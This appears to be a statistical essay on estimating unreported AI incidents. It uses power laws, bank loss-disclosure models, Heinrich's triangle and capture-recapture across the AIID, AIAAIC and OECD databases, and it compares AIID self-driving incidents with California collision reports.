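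The power law may also be wrong. Suppose costs follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $10,000, and one failure in eight costs more than $100,000. If an analyst fitted a power law only to the ten failures above $100,000, its exponent would be about 1, and it would predict 1,000 failures above $1,000. The true number would be about 70. Ten incidents are far too few to tell the two distributions apart.

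### The magnitude of completeness

Seismologists make a similar extrapolation with much better data. Earthquake magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, which *SeismoStats* (2025), a software paper, traces to work from 1939 and 1944. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Because magnitude is logarithmic, this is a power law.

The magnitude of completeness is the smallest magnitude at which a catalogue records nearly every earthquake. Below it, instruments miss some earthquakes, so the catalogue contains fewer than the law predicts. If a catalogue has 10 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, 100 of magnitude 4 or more, and 400 of magnitude 3 or more, it is probably complete down to about magnitude 4. The law predicts 1,000 of magnitude 3 or more, so about 600 are missing.

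*Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness* (2025) turns this comparison into a probability by dividing the recorded curve by the extrapolated one. For northern Xinjiang, China, one of the worst-covered of the paper's six regions, it estimates that the catalogue includes 51% of earthquakes at or above magnitude 1.86 and 59% of those at or above 2.64.

The method depends on finding a range of magnitudes where nothing is missing, because the slope of the recorded curve equals the true slope only in that range. Mistakes are common even in seismology. According to *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs* (2025), many, perhaps most, claims of new patterns in earthquakes turned out to be effects of incomplete catalogues.

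Seismologists can also estimate the chance of detection from the network of instruments, without relying on the distribution of magnitudes in the catalogue. AI incident databases have no equivalent, since nobody knows how likely newsrooms are to report failures of each severity. That likelihood also changes over time, whereas the catalogue methods in *SeismoStats* assume that completeness stays constant.

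### Publicly reported losses at banks

Banks' operational losses are a closer precedent because, like AI incidents, they become public through news reports and legal documents. These losses result from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and include fraud, rogue trading and legal settlements. Around 2000, most banks had few internal records of such losses, but commercial vendors had begun to collect data on publicly reported ones.

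de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, analysed two of these collections, OpRisk Analytics and OpVantage. Both covered losses above $1 million, taken from sources such as news reports, court filings and securities filings. The analysis used only losses in the United States. The median reported loss was $6 million in both collections, and about one loss in twenty exceeded $90 million.

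The model gives each loss a hidden threshold, and the loss becomes public only if it exceeds that threshold. Thresholds vary because disclosure depends on many things besides size, such as whether the bank settles confidentially and whether a newspaper finds the story interesting. With x as the natural logarithm of the loss in millions of dollars, the model has two parts:

density of all losses above $1 million: f(x) = exp(−x ÷ b) ÷ b

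chance that a loss becomes public: G(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(x − τ) ÷ β))

The first formula is a power law in dollars with exponent 1 ÷ b. In the second, τ is the loss with a 50% chance of becoming public, and β sets how gradually that chance rises around τ. G is the weight function, and maximum likelihood gives joint estimates of b, τ and β, as in a meta-analysis.

The two collections gave similar estimates of b, 0.64 and 0.66, which correspond to tail exponents of about 1.5. In both collections, an $86 million loss had an even chance of becoming public. One public loss in a hundred exceeded $300 million, but after correcting for selection, the model estimated that one in a hundred of all losses above $1 million exceeded about $20 million.

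The 2003 paper prints the second formula with β as a multiplier, and so gives a $500 million loss an 80% chance of becoming public and a $5 million loss a 10% chance. With those chances, only 5% of public losses would exceed about $25 million, but in the data 5% exceed $90 million. Dividing by β instead reproduces the data closely and changes the chances to about 90% and 3%.

The fitted model also implies a count of missing losses. On average, a loss above $1 million has a 1% to 2% chance of becoming public, so each public loss represents roughly 60 to 80 losses in total. To calculate how much capital a bank should hold, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues needed to know how often losses occur, and they asked banks instead of using this figure. A typical large international bank reportedly had 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year.

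They then simulated a million years of losses to find how much capital would cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. A bank with 60 losses a year would need $0.6 billion if b is 0.55, $1.4 billion if it is 0.65, and $4.0 billion if it is 0.75. The higher figures are in line with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some large banks were setting aside. This is only weak confirmation, because banks mostly chose those amounts using rules of thumb they couldn't check against loss data.

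The estimate of b also depended on the minimum loss included in the analysis. In the OpVantage data, it rose from 0.66 to 0.80 as that minimum increased from $1 million to $3 million. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it would matter for estimating the number of missing losses. Over a hundredfold range of sizes, a b of 0.66 means about 1,070 small losses for each large one, and a b of 0.80 means about 320.

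Banks had a theoretical reason to expect large losses to follow a power law. Extreme value theory shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the distribution of values above a threshold approaches a standard family, which includes the power law, as the threshold rises. But the theory applies only to the largest losses, so it gives no reason to expect the same power law to continue from a $100,000 AI failure down to a $1,000 one.

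### When reporting also follows a power law

Suppose failures follow a power law with exponent a, so the number close to size x is proportional to x^−(a + 1). If the reporting probability rises in proportion to x^c, the number of reports close to size x is proportional to

x^−(a + 1) × x^c = x^−(a − c + 1)

As long as c is smaller than a, the reports also follow a power law, with exponent a − c. We can estimate only this difference from the reports. An exponent of 0.7 could mean that a is 0.7 and severity has no effect on reporting, or that a is 1.3 and reporting rises as severity to the power 0.6.

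For example, suppose a database has about 250 incidents above $1,000, of which 10 exceed $100,000, and every failure of $10 million or more reaches it. Three explanations fit equally well between $1,000 and $10 million:

| True exponent a | Power c | Reporting probability at $1,000 | Reporting probability at $100,000 | Failures above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 250 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | about 2,800 |
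| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.06 | about 34,000 |

The curves would separate only above $10 million, where the reporting probability can't rise any further. The database would contain an average of 0.4 incidents of that size, too few to show the difference. The analyst also wouldn't see a bend that suggested missing incidents, because the reports form a straight line on a logarithmic plot in all three cases, as they would in a complete catalogue.

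The bank model can separate the two effects because G, the chance that a loss becomes public, levels off as it approaches 1. For losses well below $86 million, G rises almost exactly as a power of the loss, with c equal to 1 ÷ β, or about 1.3, and the data determine only the difference a − c, which is about 0.3. Only about 5% of public losses are larger than $86 million, so the estimate of the true exponent, a, depends heavily on a small share of the data and on the assumed shape of the curve where it levels off. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues tried a normal distribution for the hidden thresholds instead of a logistic one, the estimation often failed to converge.

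They ran into the confounding when they compared lines of business, such as retail banking and trading. The sizes of public losses differed between lines by more than chance would explain. But a model in which only reporting varied between lines fitted acceptably, and so did one in which only the loss distribution varied. They concluded that they couldn't definitively attribute the differences to either reporting or the losses themselves.

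The problem is probably harder for AI incidents. In the bank model, the hidden threshold is independent of the size of the loss. That would not hold for AI if large failures also tend to involve famous companies or novel systems. We would need outside evidence that reporting of AI incidents is close to complete above some severity, and enough incidents above that severity to estimate a slope.

### Severity codes instead of amounts

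All of these calculations need severity on a numerical scale, such as dollars, which AI incident databases rarely have. Allmendinger and colleagues could see which risks companies disclosed to investors but not what the incidents cost, so they couldn't tell whether an undisclosed incident had cost nothing or a lot.

The main alternative is to rate severity in categories. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to rate each incident in the AIID for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, which may not be very closely. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that people classify the same incidents and harms in different ways.

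*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents from June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so most of the 1,166 may have involved no financial loss. The steep decline in counts may therefore only look like a power law.

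The severity levels are also ordered, but the distances between them are unknown, so they don't determine an exponent. If the number of incidents falls tenfold from each level to the next, the exponent is 1 if each level means ten times as much harm, and 0.5 if it means a hundred times as much. Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by using measures that depend only on the order of the levels. Such measures are reasonable for describing reported harm, but extrapolation requires the distances.

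Rare coding errors can also distort the top of the scale. If the language model put 1% of the 1,166 lowest-rated incidents at level 5 by mistake, level 5 would contain about 12 errors, more than the 10 incidents recorded there. Extrapolating from the severe incidents would then multiply the errors along with the real cases.

Some severity codes are poorly suited to this estimate. Abraham and colleagues rated their 75 self-driving-car incidents using the tracker's field for national-security impact. On that scale, 33 incidents were "negligible", 39 "minor", 3 "substantial" and none "severe", although the 75 included a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in 2018. One of the three "substantial" incidents was a dispute over whether Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. In an earthquake catalogue, fewer negligible events than minor ones would suggest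 that small events were missing. Here the same pattern may not indicate missing incidents, because the scale doesn't measure injuries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a standard injury scale, such as the one police use for road crashes.

### Heinrich's triangle

Even with perfect severity data, extrapolating from reported incidents requires assuming a stable ratio between mild and severe failures. Workplace safety experts have long disputed whether such a ratio exists. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle.

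Heinrich's ratio is plausible if the same events cause accidents of every severity and luck determines the outcome. A worker who slips on an oily floor may keep their balance, bruise a knee or fracture their skull. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that many serious injuries have different causes from minor ones, and that nobody can check Heinrich's original records. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, on the day executives were visiting partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. The explosion was caused by failures in controlling the well, which a record of slips and falls could hardly have revealed.

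Managers usually apply Heinrich's accident triangle, which assumes a stable ratio of minor accidents to deaths, in the hope of preventing deaths by preventing minor accidents. Estimating mild AI incidents from severe ones uses the same kind of ratio in the other direction, and it fails for the same reason: mild and severe incidents can have different causes. For example, a fix that stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies may do nothing to stop an AI agent from deleting a company's database. If a developer halved the number of invented policies and deletions continued as before, an estimate based on deletions would miss the improvement.

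The ratio of mild to severe failures may also change as companies give AI more important work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022, with a solar company's 2025 lawsuit against Google over false AI search results that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The paper warns that rare, very expensive failures could come to dominate total losses. If this shift doubled the number of failures above $100,000 from 10 to 20, an analyst who kept the exponent at 1 would estimate 2,000 failures above $1,000 instead of 1,000, even if mild failures were no more common than before.

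The ratio is more likely to hold within one narrow type of failure. When a driverless car fails to detect an obstacle, the result may be minor damage or a death, depending on the car's speed and what it hits. Such collisions are much more like Heinrich's oily floor than a mix of incidents involving chatbots, deepfakes and credit-scoring systems is.

### Which severe harms are fully reported

Even a severe harm goes unreported if nobody notices the AI's part in it. Rich countries register nearly all deaths, including suicides, but a death certificate doesn't show whether the person had been talking to a chatbot. Relatives may never look at the conversations, so deaths linked to chatbots could be heavily under-reported.

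Secrecy keeps other severe incidents out of the databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. Large business losses are also a poor starting point for the estimate, at least without insurance records, because companies that lose money through their own AI systems have a reputation to protect.

Some serious harms never produce a distinct event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records over-represent sudden, legally visible and alarming events. A child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot may do lasting damage without a newsworthy event. For such harms, records of severe cases may be as incomplete as records of mild ones.

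Deaths in crashes of fully driverless cars are the most promising exception. Fatal crashes are hard to miss, and with nobody at the wheel, few can dispute that the AI was in control. These deaths are therefore plausibly reported almost completely, but this needs checking against official crash records.

There are still few such deaths, so the estimate would be very uncertain. If a database held three deaths, and the analyst knew that there were exactly 100 injuries for each death, the estimate would be 300 injuries. Chance variation in the number of deaths alone would give a 95% interval from about 60 to 880. The analyst also could not safely take the ratio from ordinary traffic, because driverless cars may drive more slowly, brake sooner or fail in different situations.

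California's mandatory collision reports already give a much better count than an extrapolation from deaths could, but they could be used to test the extrapolation. An analyst could predict the number of minor collisions from the severe ones in the AIID and compare the prediction with the state's records before using the method on AI systems that have no such records.

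## Estimating missing incidents from the overlap between databases

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, tag them, release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of the fish in the lake. Human rights researchers have similarly estimated deaths in Kosovo, Peru and Sudan from several incomplete lists of victims. The method seems attractive for AI incidents because several databases already exist, and because it doesn't require a fixed ratio of mild failures to severe ones.

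### The two-list estimate

Suppose one database holds n₁ failures, another holds n₂, and m failures are in both. The first database caught m ÷ n₂ of the second one's failures. If it caught the same share of all failures, dividing n₁ by that share gives the total:

number of failures = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, if the databases hold 200 and 150 failures and have 30 in common, the first contains 20% of the failures in the second. Its 200 failures are therefore about 20% of all failures, so the total is about 1,000.

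This formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is erratic when there are few matches and gives no answer when there are none. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

number of failures = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives 978. Both formulas depend on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population: both lists cover the same set of failures | Some failures fall outside one list's period or definition | Too high |
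| Correct matching | The analyst misses a match | Too high |
| | The analyst mistakes two failures for one | Too low |
| Independent lists: entering one list doesn't change a failure's chance of entering the other | One database copies from the other | Too low |
| | One database skips what the other already has | Too high |
| Equal catchability: every failure has the same chance of entering a given list | The same failures are easy for both lists to catch | Too low |
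| | Each list favours different failures | Too high |

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 1995 review that identifies independence and equal catchability as the assumptions that fail most often. Equal catchability does not hold for AI failures, because severe ones are much more likely to become public.

### When severe failures are easier to catch

In this example, two databases work independently and the analyst matches their entries perfectly, but severe failures are 40 times as likely as mild ones to enter each database:

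| | Failures | Chance of entering each list | Expected in each list | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Mild | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 10,100 | | 280 | 68 |

The two-list estimate is 280 × 280 ÷ 68, or about 1,150, roughly a ninth of the true number. The first database contains less than 3% of all failures, but the analyst puts its coverage at 24% because it contains 68 of the second database's 280 failures. That figure is too high because the second database overrepresents severe failures, which make up 29% of its entries but only 1% of all failures.

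The usual 95% interval, from about 940 to 1,350, does not reflect the problem because it accounts for chance in the number of matches but assumes that every incident is equally likely to be recorded in a given database.

With large lists, the size of the error follows a simple formula:

estimate ≈ true number ÷ (1 + C)

C is the covariance between a failure's chances of entering the two lists, divided by the product of the average chances. It is about 7.8 here. If severe failures are more likely to enter both lists, C is positive and the estimate is too low. C is zero if either list includes every failure with the same probability, so one such list, for example from a random audit, would remove this bias.

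An analyst who knows each failure's severity can apply the formula to severe and mild failures separately. The estimates are 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100 severe failures and 200 × 200 ÷ 4 = 10,000 mild ones. Both are correct, but the mild estimate depends on only four matches. The number of mild matches would be between one and eight about 96% of the time, which would give estimates from 40,000 down to 5,000. Chapman's correction averages about 9,800 over many repetitions, but it gives 8,079 with four matches and 13,466 with two.

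Failures within each severity group also differ in salience. Suppose 1,000 of the mild failures involve famous companies and have a 0.11 chance of entering each list, while the other 9,000 have a 0.01 chance. Each list still holds 200 mild failures on average, but the expected overlap rises from 4 to 13, and the estimated total falls from 10,000 to about 3,100. An analyst could split by fame as well, but each further split leaves fewer matches in each group.

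### Log-linear models for three or more lists

With three lists, a recorded failure has one of seven patterns, such as being in A and C but not in B. We want to estimate the count for the eighth pattern, failures in none of the lists. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected count for each pattern as a sum of a constant, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists and a term for all three together. The pair terms allow lists to depend on one another.

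That makes eight unknowns and only seven counts, so the analyst has to drop a term, normally the three-way one. Dropping it amounts to assuming that the dependence between A and B is the same among failures that C caught as among those it missed. The number of failures in no list is then

(in all three × only in A × only in B × only in C) ÷ (only in A and B × only in A and C × only in B and C)

Suppose we add a third list to the example, with the same chances as the first two. On average, 51.28 failures are in all three lists, 16.72 are in each pair but not the third, and 195.28 are in each list alone. The formula gives about 81,700 missing failures, but the true number is about 9,400. If the analyst instead assumes that the lists are independent, the estimated total is about 1,440. Allowing for dependence therefore turns a sevenfold underestimate of the total into an eightfold overestimate,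 even though the model that allows for it fits the seven observed counts perfectly.

### Latent-class models and the missing total

A latent-class model assumes that failures belong to hidden classes, each with its own chances of entering the lists, and that the lists are independent within a class. This is exactly how the example works, with severe and mild failures as the two classes. Yet even an analyst who knows that there are two classes, and that each has the same chance of entering every list, can't recover the total from three lists:

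| Easily caught class | Rarely caught class | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| 73 failures, chance 0.887 | 4,309 failures, chance 0.05 | about 4,400 |
| 100 failures, chance 0.8 | 10,000 failures, chance 0.02 | 10,100 |
| 118 failures, chance 0.758 | 95,418 failures, chance 0.002 | about 95,500 |

On average, each of the three populations has 51 failures that appear in all three lists, 50 in exactly two and 586 in exactly one, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the populations. A fourth list would distinguish them if there were exactly two classes, but the analyst would then have to rule out a third class that the lists rarely include.

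The statistician William Link proved in 2003 that different assumptions about how catchability varies can predict identical data but very different totals. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2024), in *The central role of the identifying assumption in population size estimation*, conclude that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption that the data can't test. They recommend that analysts who can't justify such an assumption publish no estimate.

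The lists do provide a lower limit on the total number of failures. In 1987 Anne Chao derived one that holds no matter how much the chance of being listed varies between failures, provided that each failure has the same chance of entering every list. In the three-list example, this limit is about 2,970. A smaller total would require some failures to have more than a 100% chance of entering a list. There is no upper limit, because any number of failures could have a negligible chance of entering any list.

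These models can be wrong without their confidence intervals becoming much wider. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, started with complete records of an AI agent's actions, so the true total was known. Theodoro then deleted entries from three logs at random and used a log-linear model to estimate the total. When the deletions were purely random, the 95% intervals contained the true total about 95% of the time. When deletions were made a fifth more frequent for actions that one of the logs could never record, the intervals were barely wider but contained the true total only 19% of the time.

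### Modern slavery and migrant deaths

Researchers have argued over these assumptions most publicly in estimates of modern slavery. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser at Britain's Home Office, used lists from police, charities, local authorities and others to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The lists contained 2,744 people, most of whom were on only one list, so the estimate depended on a small number of overlaps.

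Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2021) objected that the lists violated the method's assumptions and that the estimate was unreliable. The error could go in either direction. A charity that refers victims to the police creates extra overlap between lists, which makes the estimate too low. But a victim whom one organisation rescues may never come to another's attention, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Binette and Steorts (2022) tested such models on parts of the data whose true size they knew. These tests can expose a bad model, but they can't show that people missing from every list resemble those who appear on at least one.

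Deaths at sea are a more favourable case. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, by Gregor Zens and Zoe Sigman, uses records from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project. From 2014 to 2025 the project recorded 1,562 fatal incidents on the route, with 25,712 people dead or missing. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources given in each record into four lists: international organisations (which reported 72% of the incidents), media (30%), charities and other non-governmental groups (17%) and governments (11%).

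Their latent-class model gives each class its own reporting probabilities and distribution of deaths. One class might consist of small boats that sink far from the European coast, with few deaths and little chance of a report. The classes stay the same throughout the period, but their shares can change every half-year. The model estimates how many incidents of each class are missing and draws a number of deaths for each missing incident. Multiplying the number of missing incidents by the average recorded death toll would overstate the missing deaths, because missing incidents tend to be smaller.

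The 95% intervals are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The project therefore recorded 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. The estimated reporting probability rises from slightly above 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones. Most alternative groupings of sources and time periods gave similar totals, but all the estimates assume that the lists are independent within a class. If journalists learn of sinkings from charities, the true numbers are probably higher.

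All four lists also come from one project's files, and its staff may not have recorded every source. Zens and Sigman expect missing source labels to make their estimates of incidents too low. With the two-list formula, however, missing labels can make the estimate too high. Suppose two sources each report 300 incidents and share 100, which gives an estimate of 900. If half of the shared incidents are labeled with only one source, split evenly between the two, each list falls to 275 and the overlap to 50, and the estimate rises to about 1,510. Zens and Sigman propose auditing some incidents, which would help determine how many labels are missing.

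We could sort the sources in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in the same way, since its incidents link to news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. But the conditions for estimating missing incidents would be much worse, because a death or disappearance at sea is easier to define than an AI failure, and its chance of being reported probably varies far less with severity.

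### Dependence between AI incident databases

The obvious lists of AI failures to compare are the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Like the other two, AIAAIC depends heavily on the press, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Paeth and colleagues observe that AIAAIC and AIM index similar public reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably use substantially overlapping sources.

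All three databases will probably miss a failure that no newspaper covers and catch one that many newspapers cover. This shared source makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, where each database independently collected most of what the press reported, capture-recapture would accurately estimate the number of AI failures the press reported but show almost nothing about the failures that journalists never heard of.

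Some of the dependence is more direct, because AIAAIC had submitted incidents to the AIID. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, it had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024, when AIAAIC's own database had 905. If the two databases had independently found another 100 incidents in common, the two-list estimate would be about 5,720 excluding AIAAIC's submissions and 4,760 including them.

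Adding a list that misses incidents for different reasons can greatly improve the estimate. In a second experiment, Theodoro let real logging software lose records when its components crashed. Two of the three logs recorded activity as it happened, and the experiment interrupted both at the same time. The third recorded the state of the system at the end. Of 300 runs, 277 passed integrity checks. In those runs, the interval based on all three logs contained the true number 269 times, compared with 10 times for the interval based on only the two activity logs. For AI failures, another database built from news stories would be like another activity log, whereas hospital records or insurance claims could serve as the third log.

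### Definitions, duplicates and matching

Differences in definition push the estimate the other way. AIAAIC has entries for Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images and for journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Another database could deliberately exclude both because its definition requires harm. The formula counts each exclusion as a missed incident, so it overestimates the total. To avoid this, an analyst would have to remove every entry that doesn't fit both definitions and compare only periods that ended long enough ago for late entries to have been added.

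AIM's four-day window is another problem, because later coverage of an event can become a separate entry. If AIM has 50% more entries than events and the analyst matches only one entry to each AIID incident, the estimate is 50% too high. Matching all the duplicates also increases the overlap, which cancels some of the error. It could make the estimate too low, since the most widely covered events probably produce the most duplicates and are the most likely to be in the AIID. When Theodoro duplicated just one entry in twenty in all three logs, the intervals contained the true number only 9% of the time.

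It is also hard to tell which entries describe the same event. The AIID and AIAAIC have only six data fields in common, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and none is a shared identification number. An analyst would have to compare titles, descriptions, dates and companies. Dates are unreliable, and one database may treat a lawsuit as part of the original incident while another lists it separately.

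Theodoro measured how much approximate matching worsens the estimates, using logs from an agent that handled infrastructure requests. With exact identifiers, 95% of the intervals contained the true number of actions. Matching entries by the action's effect lowered this to 40%, because different actions with the same effect were mistaken for matches.

Missed matches are just as serious. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merges aviation safety records from several countries. Better matching increased the number of events with more than one source from 7,558 to 10,757 without adding any records. If the lists stay the same length, a 42% larger overlap reduces a two-list estimate by about 30%. Even then, only 3.85% of events had more than one source, so most conclusions about overlap depend on a small part of the data.

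### The missing overlap count

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published how many incidents any two of the three main AI incident databases share. Researchers who combine them usually want a single clean dataset, so they either remove the duplicates or leave them in without counting them.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* takes the first approach. Its 1,331 incidents involving children consist of 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These counts add up to 1,331 because each incident is counted under only one database, so they don't show the overlap. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* takes the second approach. It pools 7,027 entries from AIM, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID, and warns that one incident can appear several times.

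The merged dataset by Allmendinger and colleagues, which has 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, comes closest to giving the overlap. Subtracting 2,872 from the sum of the two databases' sizes doesn't give a reliable figure, because small uncertainties in those sizes change the result greatly. With 1,478 entries in AIAAIC and 1,460 in the AIID (the AIID's total in spring 2026), the overlap is 66 and the two-list estimate is about 32,700. With 1,697 in the AIID (its highest incident number in September), the overlap is 303 and the estimate is about 8,300. Neither estimate is usable, particularly since the merged dataset leaves out incidents before 2016 and combines related entries. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their data, so another team could probably count the overlap properly.

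Even with a proper count, we would still learn little about failures that almost never become public. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are also in the AIID, and 27 if none are, but they estimated about 4 million harmful conversations. Nearly all of those conversations were private and had no outcome that a newspaper would report, so they did not affect the overlap.

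## What fuller records show about which failures get reported

Unlike the overlap between incident databases, a record that doesn't depend on publicity can show how many failures never became public, if it covers the same kind of failure as the databases. California has required companies to report collisions of self-driving test cars since 2014, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID). Researchers who study drug side effects, protests and wars have gone further by checking which individual events reached the public record.

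### Driverless cars in the AIID and in California's records

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's monthly counts of self-driving-car incidents from January 2019 with the monthly counts of collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The counts ranged from 0 to 4 incidents in the AIID and from 0 to 22 collisions in the DMV reports.

The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, at a lag of two months, and no shift made it statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the lag to slow media coverage, but they appear to have dated the AIID incidents by when the crash happened, in which case slow coverage wouldn't move them to a later month.

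They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the counts. The AIID and DMV data gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. They then searched for sudden shifts and found three in the AIID series and five in the DMV series, of which only two coincided.

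The most striking contrast comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, whose DMV collision reports fell from 6–8 a month to almost none after it suspended operations in October 2023. The AIID's incident level rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant and amounts to only about two extra incidents on the scale of the AIID's monthly counts.

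These results are a good reason not to use the AIID to track collisions. The comparison can't show that the AIID selects crashes by newsworthiness, partly because the two series cover different vehicles and places.

The rule in force at the time, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, applied to collisions on public roads that caused damage, injury or death, and only to cars operating under a testing permit, so it didn't cover robotaxis that carried passengers commercially under a deployment permit. The AIID has no such limits and includes crashes in other states, crashes of Teslas with a human driver supervising, and events that weren't collisions, such as the dispute over how Tesla described its software. Abraham and colleagues didn't exclude Teslas or concentrate on California until a later step, when they read the incidents to see what a panel of experts could learn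 from them.

Abraham and colleagues also give the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but their statistics cover 85. Eighty-five months from January 2019 would end in January 2026, almost a year after their AIID data stop. If they counted the extra months as having no AIID incidents, this would distort the correlation. They give the lowest monthly number of DMV collisions as zero in one place and as one or more in another.

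### Why rare reports weaken the correlation

Even if both series covered the same crashes, and every crash were equally likely to be reported, the monthly counts would be only weakly correlated. Suppose 9 collisions happen in one month and 14 in the next, and one in 15 reaches the AIID. The AIID will receive 0.6 incidents on average in the first month and 0.9 in the second. The actual counts will mostly be zero or one in both months, so chance will hide most of the increase.

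If p is the reporting probability, and we know the mean and variance of the monthly number of collisions,

expected correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − p) × mean ÷ (p × variance))

Abraham and colleagues had 793 DMV reports, or about 9.3 a month over 85 months. The AIID averaged 0.62 incidents a month over its whole history. If all of those had been California test collisions, p would be 0.62 ÷ 9.3, or about 0.067.

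The published figures don't include the variance of the DMV counts, so we have to try several values. If collisions followed a Poisson distribution, the variance would equal the mean, and the expected correlation would be 0.26. The counts range from 0 to 22, which suggests more variation than that. With a variance of 20, the expected correlation is 0.36. If half of the AIID's incidents happened outside California or involved vehicles without a testing permit, it falls to about 0.19.

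With 85 months of data, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. The observed 0.123 is therefore about what we might see if the AIID recorded a small random share of California's collisions along with crashes from elsewhere.

The poor agreement on phases has a similar explanation. Months without AIID incidents, 46 of the 85, automatically counted as "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV data never fell into that phase, so the two datasets could not agree in those months. But if monthly AIID counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.62, about 54% of months will have no incidents, which matches the observed share. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance.

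Cruise's suspension left no visible drop in the AIID, which is unsurprising. At a reporting probability of 0.067, seven fewer collisions a month would remove about one AIID incident every two months.

The correlation can't distinguish random reporting from reporting by severity. Suppose one collision in 15 causes a serious injury, and the AIID records all of those and no others. As long as a collision's severity doesn't depend on how many others happen that month, the expected correlation is the same as if the AIID had picked one collision in 15 at random.

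To find out which crashes get reported, an analyst would have to look for each of the 793 DMV collisions in the AIID, which is possible because the DMV's form asks for a full description of each one. The analyst could then compare the share found for crashes with and without injuries, or for famous and obscure companies. The search would probably produce about 50 matches at most, which would be enough to detect a large difference between two groups but not to estimate a detailed curve of reporting probability against severity.

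### How complete mandatory crash reports are

Matching would measure the AIID against only the crashes that companies reported, not all that happened. The national reporting system has the same limitation. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving while engaged, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

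The threshold for reporting a crash depends on the driving system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a Level 2 crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed and many that caused only property damage.

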